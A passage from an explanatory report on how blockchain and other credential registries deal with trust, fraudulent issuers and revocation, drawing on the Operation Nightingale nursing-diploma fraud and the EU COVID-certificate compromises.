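Baldi and colleagues first suggested a certificate authority. Ordinary certificates can hold the type of key that Ethereum uses, so an authority could certify the same key an issuer uses to write to the ledger. In the EU, a certificate from a qualified provider could also give the diploma legal standing. The researchers saw the loss of decentralisation as the main drawback. Solano's employer probably wouldn't mind, since employers already depend on certificate authorities whenever they check a signed PDF. People who chose a blockchain to avoid such authorities have the most reason to object.

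Domain records, which OpenCerts uses, are cheaper because a university already has a domain, and they give the employer something familiar to check. But an employer in another country may not know whether Halvern's real domain ends in .edu, .ac.uk or something else, and a domain can change hands after a university closes. The employer needs to get the correct domain from an independent source, such as a ministry's list of universities.

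In 2019, Baldi and colleagues expected DIDs to restore a fully decentralised system in the medium term. By 2026, Zonneveld, Baldi and their co-author had concluded that DIDs do not remove the need for trusted authorities. A DID can protect an identifier from tampering, but somebody still has to confirm the facts attached to it, including the university's name. The researchers suggest that national authorities could do this by issuing signed credentials to universities. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let somebody prove a fact without revealing anything else. These could be useful for students, but universities seem to have little reason to hide facts about their own identity.

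They also propose a ledger that anyone can read but only approved institutions can write to. A consortium would decide which institutions to approve. This would keep an outsider from adding an entry in Halvern's name and spread the power to approve issuers over several organisations. The employer would still have to trust the consortium's decisions.

*Identity-Bound Academic Credentials on Blockchain* (Frutuoso, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed recent design for an accreditation list. It adapts an Ethereum standard for regulated financial assets, which already includes a register of trusted issuers. In the adapted version, the register records which institutions may issue which types of certificate. Halvern would have to be on the register and have permission to write to Solano's identity record on the ledger. An outsider claiming to be Halvern would fail the register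 check.

Frutuoso and colleagues also let the university correct or revoke a diploma, and they keep sensitive details off the ledger. Blockcerts and the University of Nicosia both have ways to revoke certificates, so Frutuoso and colleagues somewhat overstate the contrast when they describe older systems as unable to do so. Their point about accreditation is stronger. Still, their working prototype can't settle who should decide which schools go on the register, or how quickly a school should be removed if it turns out to be dishonest.

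### Nursing diplomas for sale

A real school can issue a false diploma, as nursing schools in Florida did. Operation Nightingale is a US investigation into nursing schools whose owners and staff sold diplomas and transcripts to people who had not completed the training. On 25 January 2023, investigators searched premises in five states and 25 people faced charges, according to *2023 Operation Nightingale Enforcement Action*, a page from the US health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG). Fierce Healthcare's *DOJ charges 25 in alleged scheme that sold thousands of fake degrees* put the number of diplomas at more than 7,600, from three schools that had since closed. Buyers paid up to $15,000. Courts convicted 30 defendants in this first phase.

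In September 2025, prosecutors announced charges against 12 more people and put the number of fake diplomas at about 7,300. According to *Fraud Charges Filed Against 12 Defendants in Phase II of Operation Nightingale*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida, the schools had once been authorized to issue diplomas and transcripts for nursing students. All of the schools have since closed.

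A nursing school owner pleaded guilty in June 2026 after a two-week trial. Prosecutors had shown that she was responsible for 2,956 fraudulent diplomas between April 2018 and October 2025, according to *Owner of Two South Florida Nursing Schools Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida. About 2,274 of the buyers passed the national nursing exam and could get a licence. The exam was a poor substitute for checking their training, because buyers could pass it without doing any hands-on clinical work, which Florida requires nursing programmes to make at least half of their curriculum.

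The schools sold ordinary diplomas and transcripts, not blockchain credentials, but a registry would have accepted them because the named school did issue them. They would also have passed checks based on a certificate authority, a domain record or a list of accredited issuers. A hospital that called the school to check could have reached the people selling the diplomas.

A ledger would have exposed backdated diplomas because their entries would have been later than the dates on the diplomas. But it might not have revealed the scale of the fraud, because a Merkle root for four diplomas is the same length as one for 4,000. A regulator who wanted to compare the number of diplomas with the number of students would have had to demand the figures from the school.

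A registry could make wrongly issued diplomas easier to detect if schools had to record enrolments and clinical placements when they happened, and if the hospitals that hosted the placements signed those records. Someone who bought a diploma in 2025 would then lack years of earlier entries, which nobody could backdate. A dishonest school could still enrol invented students, but it would have to plan years ahead and involve a hospital. The added record-keeping may be worthwhile for nursing diplomas, though probably not for every chemistry degree.

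Revocation would have been difficult too. The school's owner would normally control the key for revoking diplomas, so a court or regulator would need its own way to revoke them. Removing the whole school from an accreditation list would be quicker, but it could also invalidate the diplomas of any students who had done the work. If the removal affected only future diplomas, the diplomas already sold would all stay valid.

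### COVID certificates for Hitler and Mickey Mouse

The EU's COVID certificates had a stronger verification system than most diplomas, and it didn't use a blockchain. Each certificate was a QR code with a digital signature, which an app checked with a public key. The European Commission ran a central gateway that stored these keys for all participating countries.

In late October 2021, a health certificate appeared online in the name of Adolf Hitler, with a birth date of 1 January 1900. Threatpost (2021) scanned it two days later with Italy's official app, which showed a green light. A certificate for Mickey Mouse also passed, but one for SpongeBob SquarePants no longer passed. Early reports blamed a stolen signing key. The Connexion's *France and Poland open probe into Hitler and Spongebob health passes* reported that the breach was thought to have started in North Macedonia.

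Educated Guesswork's blog post *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it*, written before the cause was clear, explains why it mattered whether somebody had stolen a key or misused an issuing system. If somebody misused the system, the authorities can shut off access and, provided they have good records of what it issued, cancel the false certificates one by one. A thief with the key can keep making certificates with any name and date, so the authorities have to withdraw the key, which also invalidates every honest certificate signed with it.

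They could instead publish a list of all the valid certificates, but the list would be very large. For Poland's population of nearly 40 million, with a shortened hash for each person, it would need:

40,000,000 × 16 bytes = 640 megabytes

Every checker's phone would have to download that list or ask a server about each certificate, which could let the server track people's movements.

The Commission told Threatpost that the signing keys had not been compromised. Someone with valid login details for a national system, or someone misusing them, had apparently generated the certificates. This was less serious than a key compromise, and the countries agreed to block the two fraudulent certificates.

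Wrongly issued certificates seem to have been rare across the EU. Member states had issued more than 1.72 billion certificates in total by 1 March 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022). The Commission mentions only a "small number" that were issued fraudulently, typically by individual staff at authorised issuers.

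French figures suggest a larger problem. Police had detected 182,000 fake passes by 20 December 2021, according to Euronews' *French police have detected 182,000 fake COVID passes in six months* (2021), and some of the 400 investigations involved health professionals. Ten days later the count was 192,483. Even if all of these had been validly signed EU certificates, they would equal only about one in 9,000 of the EU total. But that ratio compares one country's fakes with certificates from the whole EU, and it includes only the fakes police had found.

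A ledger would have recorded the Hitler certificate like any other. It could have helped with the clean-up by giving investigators a permanent list of everything the system had issued and when. They could have searched that list for certificates issued without a vaccination or test. Educated Guesswork recommends keeping such a log, which doesn't require a blockchain. An ordinary protected database is enough, as long as the people who can issue certificates can't also edit the log.

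### Logins and passes in the wrong hands

French police also investigated people who used somebody else's login. *182 000 faux passes sanitaires générés depuis leur instauration*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, describes one investigation whose early findings indicate that a gang obtained pharmacists' login details and created between 5,000 and 10,000 passes, for a profit of around two million euros. The gang didn't need a signing key, because the official system signed whatever a logged-in pharmacist entered. Halvern would face the same danger if a thief learned the registry clerk's password, however well Larkfield's program protected the key.

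A Blockcerts user proposed requiring several keys to issue a diploma, so that a single stolen key would be useless, as would a copy kept by a dismissed employee. Kim expressed interest in the idea for future versions. The developers also recommended that universities watch their ledger addresses for unexpected batches. That works only if Halvern compares each batch with its official list of graduates, because the ledger entry doesn't show which diplomas the batch contains.

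A genuine document can also be used by the wrong person. The French interior minister told parliament that police had fined 1,919 people by 30 December 2021 for lending their health pass to someone else, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Lutte contre la fraude aux passes sanitaires*. The passes were valid, so scanning the code could not reveal the loan, and the checker also had to compare the name with an identity document.

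An employer should do the same with a diploma. Blockcerts also lets Solano use her secret key to show that the diploma is hers. This protects well against someone who copies her file without her knowledge, but much less well if she helps a friend by lending the key along with the diploma.

Forgers could also imitate the verification website. The Blockcerts developers warn that somebody could easily alter a verifier that runs inside a web page so that it approves false documents, though they give no example of this happening. In the two Italian studies, the verification tools were genuine and only the issuers' pages were false. An employer therefore has to choose both the verifier and the university's web address independently of the applicant. For important decisions, the developers advise running the verifier on an isolated network with a local copy of the ledger, which is more than most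 personnel departments could manage.

### Revocations that arrive late

Finding a false document doesn't immediately stop people from using it. Paul-André Colombani, a member of parliament, said in the same debate that only 3,600 of the 182,000 fake passes known in France, about 2%, were on the official blacklist on 29 December 2021. He attributed this to a lack of technical tools to deactivate passes during criminal proceedings.

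The delay was longer across borders. Several EU countries could revoke their own certificates, but an app in another country could not detect the revocation unless the countries exchanged lists. The EU adopted a system for exchanging them in March 2022, about five months after the Hitler certificate appeared. Countries could then download one another's lists daily, according to Agence Europe's *European system to identify fake EU Covid certificates*. Even then, the rules bound only the central gateway. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2022)753* (2022) explains that each country could choose how to pass the lists on to its own checking apps.

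Diploma registries have less need for speed than border checks during a pandemic, but a revocation can go unnoticed for longer. An employer usually checks a diploma once, before hiring. If Halvern revokes Solano's degree three years later, the registry may show this within minutes, but the employer may never look. In fields such as nursing, where a false qualification could endanger people, it makes sense for employers and licensing boards to recheck diplomas periodically.

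### When the school or the registry closes

Blockcerts diplomas depend on the issuer's web page, so the developers advise universities to give the page a permanent address, though they call this a very short-term solution. Somebody still has to maintain the page and pay for it.

The company or project behind a registry can also become unavailable. Block.co's suspension in June 2026 cut off its public verification service, though no university had closed. In the thread where Justin asked whether blockchain certificates were useless, somebody later offered a project called Crypto Certificates for sale because they had no time to maintain it. A university that chooses a registry should find out whether other software can check the diplomas, and arrange for a national archive or ministry to keep copies of its key and revocation lists.

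Preserving the Florida nursing schools' records would not be enough to show which graduates were trained. An employer who receives a 2019 diploma from one of these schools can no longer call the school, and a surviving ledger entry would look the same whether the nurse did the training or bought the diploma. To tell the difference, the employer would need evidence from outside the school, such as a hospital's record that the student had worked on its wards.
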